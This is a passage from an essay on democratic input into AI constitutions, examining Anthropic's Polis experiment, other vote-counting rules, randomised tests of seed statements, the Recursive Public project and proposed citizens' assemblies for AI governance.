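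The tester should count the surviving principles separately for each list length, because a list of 60 ideas can't hold all 95 of the original ones, and some principles will drop out of the shortest version however popular they are. Thirty-four of the 75 principles combine several statements, so the tester also has to decide beforehand whether such a principle survives only if all its statements do or even if just one does.

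Every statement that passed Anthropic's test would also have won a simple majority, but so would many others. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that 81.7 per cent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. At that rate, majority rule would have kept about 225 of Anthropic's 275 statements, roughly twice as many as the organisers used. With more principles to choose from, training would have drawn each of the original ones less often.

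A harder test is to keep the list the same length and rank the statements by total support. According to *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, such a list can leave out the views of a 49 per cent minority altogether. Anthropic's participants were much less divided than that, so most of the changes would probably affect statements near the cut-off.

A tester can also move gradually from one rule to another. The Collective Dialogues team ranked statements by support in the least favourable group. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, it admitted that this measure ignores the size of groups and lets the least agreeable one dominate. It proposed giving each group's agreement the weight

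e^(α(b − a)) × s^β,

where a is the group's agreement with the statement, b is the lowest agreement in any group, and s is the group's size. A higher α gives more weight to groups that dislike the statement, and a higher β gives more weight to large groups. Take statement X from the earlier example, which had the support of everyone in a group of 800 and half of a group of 200. The square-root weighting that gave it 83 per cent corresponds to α at 0 and β at ½. Raising α to 2 lowers the score to 71 per cent. As α rises further, the score falls towards 50 per cent. A tester could report the settings at which each principle drops out.

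The opinion groups are the least robust part of the calculation. Polis recalculates them repeatedly while people vote, and each calculation starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exported votes. When he kept Polis's other settings but grouped people afresh from the final votes, he got the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. A fresh calculation might therefore split Anthropic's participants into three or more groups instead of two. Gelauff does not claim that the fresh groups are more correct.

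*Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023), a study of public feedback on the city budget in Austin, Texas, shows how to check whether groups of responses are stable. It sorted the responses into two, three and four groups, then repeated the grouping on random resamples. With three groups, a response kept the same label 98.6 per cent of the time in the 2020 data and 96.7 per cent in the 2021 data. The choice of three was still a judgement, made because three groups gave "the sharpest insights and picture".

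Nobody appears to have published a re-run of Anthropic's votes under other rules. The closest comparison uses data from another platform, Remesh. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) tested several ways of choosing a small set of opinions. They measured, among other things, how many people approved of nothing in the set and whether it included an opinion with support across political groups. No method was best on every measure. Their own rule, which balances proportional representation with variety, offered the best compromise for sets of about one to five opinions. This isn't strong evidence about a constitution with 75 principles, but it suggests that organisers will have to choose between rules with different strengths.

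Even a principle that survives every version may have little influence on the model. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes testing this by keeping the principles fixed and varying how they are combined into a decision. One method gives a language model the whole constitution and asks it to choose between two answers. Another takes a majority vote among the principles. If the methods often lead to different choices, much of the decision depends on who or what applies the written text.

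A recount also can't show how people would have voted on statements they never saw, and moderators deleted about 850 statements in Anthropic's experiment. Gelauff has some evidence on deletions in general, from 1,212 statements that had received at least ten votes before moderators rejected them. These drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements, mainly because more people passed, with no significant difference in disagreement. Moderators may therefore mostly remove statements that people find unclear or irrelevant, but there is no such evidence for statements rejected before anyone voted.

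### Randomising the seeds

A recount also can't show whether Anthropic's 21 seed statements affected what people wrote, because every participant joined a conversation that began with the same seeds. To test this, an organiser needs to run a new experiment that randomly assigns participants to different seeds.

An organiser comparing two sets of seeds needs several conversations for each set. People on Polis read one another's statements, so one early contributor can send a whole conversation in an unusual direction. Dividing 1,000 people between two conversations with different seeds therefore gives only two observations. With two conversations per set, there are six ways to assign the seeds to the four conversations, so even the clearest possible difference would arise by chance one time in six. With five per set, there are 252 ways, and the chance falls to one in 252.

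Ten conversations of 100 people each would need about as many participants as Anthropic recruited. Five could start with the company's seeds and five with seeds from, say, disability groups, trade unions and religious organisations. People who didn't know which seeds each conversation had used would then sort the participants' own statements into themes. If a theme appeared in all five conversations with one set of seeds and none of the other five, the seeds would probably be the reason. A new random sample could then vote on statements from all ten conversations. If these voters agreed with the statements about as often as the original participants had, the seeds would have affected what people wrote but not how they voted.

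Smaller conversations may also leave fewer gaps in the votes. In Gelauff's data, the typical participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements in conversations short enough to finish, compared with 15 per cent in open-ended ones. People in the shorter conversations also cast slightly more votes. The comparison isn't randomised, so the organisers of short conversations may have recruited keener people.

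There is no known randomised test of seeds, so the best available evidence is again observational. The median organiser in Gelauff's collection wrote 23 seeds, so Anthropic's number was ordinary. People disagreed with seeds in 29.4 per cent of votes and with participants' statements in 17 per cent, so organisers evidently don't write only seeds that everybody will accept. Some include controversial seeds on purpose, as Anthropic did, but the figures don't show how those seeds influence what people write next.

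Polis normally favours popular statements when it chooses what to show. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the weight of one that everyone opposes, if they are otherwise alike. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all statements equal weight. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment, since comparing conversations from before and during it could show how much the usual weighting affects results.

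Researchers have run at least one randomised trial of the last stage, when an organiser summarises the votes. Gelauff describes a 2024 trial in which Naveen Venkat showed summaries from different algorithms to a nationally representative sample. People felt better represented by the summaries from a social choice theory method than by those from Polis's method.

An organiser could make any of these tests too easy by comparing only seeds or rules that it expects to give the same result. It should therefore let critics nominate some of the alternatives, and publish the full list before it looks at the outcome.

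### The Recursive Public

After a test, the organiser still controls the next experiment. The Recursive Public, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023, tried to share some of that control. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community of civic technologists, ran it with Chatham House, a British think tank, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. According to *Recursive Public*, the team wanted to find out about 1,000 people's priorities for governing AI and "how they might approach collective decision-making on specific issues". The project's main idea was recursion, in which the results of one discussion feed into the next, sometimes among different people.

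| Group | People | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | 528 | Priorities for AI governance | 171 of 389 statements had at least 90% agreement |
| Youth, from a global Chatham House network | 327 | Human rights and local differences | 2 of 51 statements had at least 70% agreement |
| Taiwan | 212 | Human rights and local differences | 43 of 75 statements had at least 70% agreement |

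The groups add up to 1,067 people, though the team reports just over 700 participants in its online consultations. People voted on Polis and added their own statements. The open question about priorities didn't produce clear opinion groups, so the team also used Talk to the City, software that groups statements by meaning instead of grouping people by their votes. The result was nine themes, including digital rights, the environmental cost of AI and geopolitics. An analyst named and described the themes, and the team accepted that other analysts might reasonably have interpreted them differently.

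Agreement was much lower on the narrower question, particularly in the youth group. However, the groups consisted of different people, so the question may not explain the whole difference. The count also leaves out shared opposition to an idea. For example, 79 per cent of the young people who took a side opposed giving different answers on women's rights in different countries.

In Taiwan, about 40 people met in person. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they argued heavily about who should have the final say. The international group partly answered a similar question about regulation. Eighty-three people agreed, and four disagreed, that global rules should involve civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers. Participants also rejected a world government or single global agency for AI but supported a permanent international forum.

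These are opinions about who should govern AI. The team reported no separate vote on how to recruit participants, count their votes or choose the next question, so it only partly met its aim of learning how people would approach collective decisions.

The team designed the first round itself, choosing the platform, writing the seed statements and moderating the statements, though it logged every moderation decision. It had no recruitment budget and found people through professional contacts, social media and newsletters. Just over half of the international group lived in the United Kingdom, just over half worked in or around AI, and about 65 per cent were men. vTaiwan also doesn't aim for a representative sample, but it tries to bring the relevant interests into a discussion. For a consultation on Uber, those interests were taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and officials. It is harder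 to justify letting a group in which half the people work around AI set the agenda for everybody else.

The recursion was limited too. The question about human rights and local differences closely matched a sample question in OpenAI's grant call, whereas participants in the first round had been most divided on geopolitics, security and international governance. The team acknowledged it needed more time to test how one round could feed into another. The pilot also had no decision-maker at the end, a role Taiwan's parliament usually had in vTaiwan's earlier work. The team sent its results to OpenAI and recommended a follow-up in which participants would have limited power over one concrete industry decision.

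A future organiser could apply recursion to the procedure itself. The first group could compare three counting rules on worked examples and choose one for the second group's vote. The second group could then keep that rule or ask for another, so participants would not be limited to the three rules the organiser first chose.

### Bodies outside the company

Frazier's assembly of 100 randomly chosen Americans, the People's AI Constitution Council, would have a say over which models the federal government may buy. Its members would choose the three constitutions from texts submitted by AI companies, non-profit and university research groups, and members of the public who gather at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would check the submissions for gaps and risks and test models trained on them. The chosen constitutions would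 stand for two years, unless CAISI recalled the council because AI capabilities had changed. The next council could keep, amend or replace them.

That last power is a clear improvement on Anthropic's experiment, because participants there could not revisit anything. But the council could choose only from the texts that reached it. A member of the public would need 100,000 signatures to compete with a company's own document, so all three winners could come from companies. CAISI would also be more than a neutral adviser, because it would help prepare the council's training, assess its options and suggest amendments. A company that disliked the result could give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks many private customers would also come to prefer approved models.

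Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, sees a council of this kind as a way to move from public input to public oversight. Rose, who works for IBM but writes in a personal capacity, would have the public set the values and priorities while experts do the technical work. This division is sensible in principle, but Anthropic's moderators blurred it when they removed the statement about reporting illegal activity.

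Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, propose a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, a subject the company experiments left out. They compare rival companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. The hunters all prefer the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare instead.

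Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing while the other slows down is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a company thinks the other will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better only when p is above two-thirds. Landemore and Tang therefore want to reassure each side about the other through independent verification and a witness that everybody trusts. They doubt that evaluators the companies engage could reassure a rival government. But reassurance works only if they are right about the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5, a company would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do.

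The founders of a global assembly would also have to decide how it should represent humanity, since the assembly could not make that choice before it existed. Allocating 100 seats by population would give India about 18 and the United States about four, while allocating the same number to every country would give Tuvalu as many as India. Both arrangements have defenders.

*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a report whose executive summary appears on the Social Science Research Council's MediaWell site, recommends linking many local and national assemblies to the institutions that govern AI. Leaders would create "docking points", places in global forums where they hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations. The report identifies the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as the first opportunities. Funders would pay for community assemblies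 and for the institutions that link them to these forums. The forums would not have to adopt the assemblies' conclusions, so the process would still be consultation. However, if assemblies with different organisers, briefings and voting rules reach the same conclusion, no single organiser's choices can easily explain it.

| Proposal | What moves outside the company | What the founders still choose |
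|---|---|---|
| Frazier's council | Which constitutions qualify a model for federal contracts | Size and term, signature threshold, number of winners, training material, CAISI's role |
| Landemore's global assembly | A public judgement on the pace of AI development | Allocation of seats, method of drawing lots, languages, briefing, funding |
| Citizens' Track | The public evidence that reaches global forums | Which assemblies get money, which get a hearing, who summarises their results |

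Founders of a public body can still be more accountable than a company's research team. If Congress created Frazier's council, voters could remove the legislators who set its size and powers. A global assembly has no electorate that could remove its founders, so they would need to let members change the rules.

The Collective Intelligence Project offers a smaller form of independence through its Community Models framework, which lets any group use Polis to write a constitution for an open-source model. The community controls the principles, but it starts with group-aware consensus, the counting rule that the Collective Intelligence Project built into the method.

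### What helps people accept losing

Some participants won't get what they want, whoever designs the procedure. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as legitimate anyway "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 181 online workers in the United States to test what might increase it.

Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and always saw a decision that went against them. About half had previously spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, regardless of whether they had been interviewed, saw a chart of other participants' predicted positions, where they could read and listen to the experiences behind those positions.

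Among people who had not done the interview, the chart increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though this result was less certain (p = 0.06). The chart had no measurable effect on support for the policies, so people seem to have become more accepting of the decision without changing their minds about the policies themselves.

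The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the chart's effect on trust to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who did the interview may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, an organiser who asks participants for hours of effort should be especially careful to explain why it rejected their proposals.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys. The decisions were simulated, and the researchers selected the profiles on the chart so that average support matched the result each participant would see. Participants came to trust an outcome that no real majority had chosen. A company could use the same features to make an unfair process feel fair, so an outside evaluator should examine the votes as well as the participants' trust in them.

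The sample was small, the decisions had no consequences, and nobody saw a result they liked, so it isn't clear how the effects would carry over to a real dispute about a chatbot. But in 22 follow-up interviews, participants asked for vote totals, reasons for the decision and a chance to revise it, all of which an organiser could easily provide. One objected that majority support alone was "not a reason". Polis doesn't notify people when a moderator rejects their statement. Sending a short explanation would take little effort, and participants could point out mistakes while they could still be corrected.

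### A checklist for judging a process

An outside judge should worry most about a choice that an interested party made, that changed the result, and that nobody else can reverse. Four questions help to find such choices:

1. Who made the choice, and did they stand to gain from a particular result?
2. What alternatives did they have, and did they publish their reasons before they saw the outcome?
3. Would a reasonable alternative have changed the result? A recount can answer this for voting rules, but seeds, samples and remits need a new trial. If nobody has run one, the answer is unknown.
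4. Who can reverse the choice, and when? Participants who can only send feedback to the organiser don't have this power.
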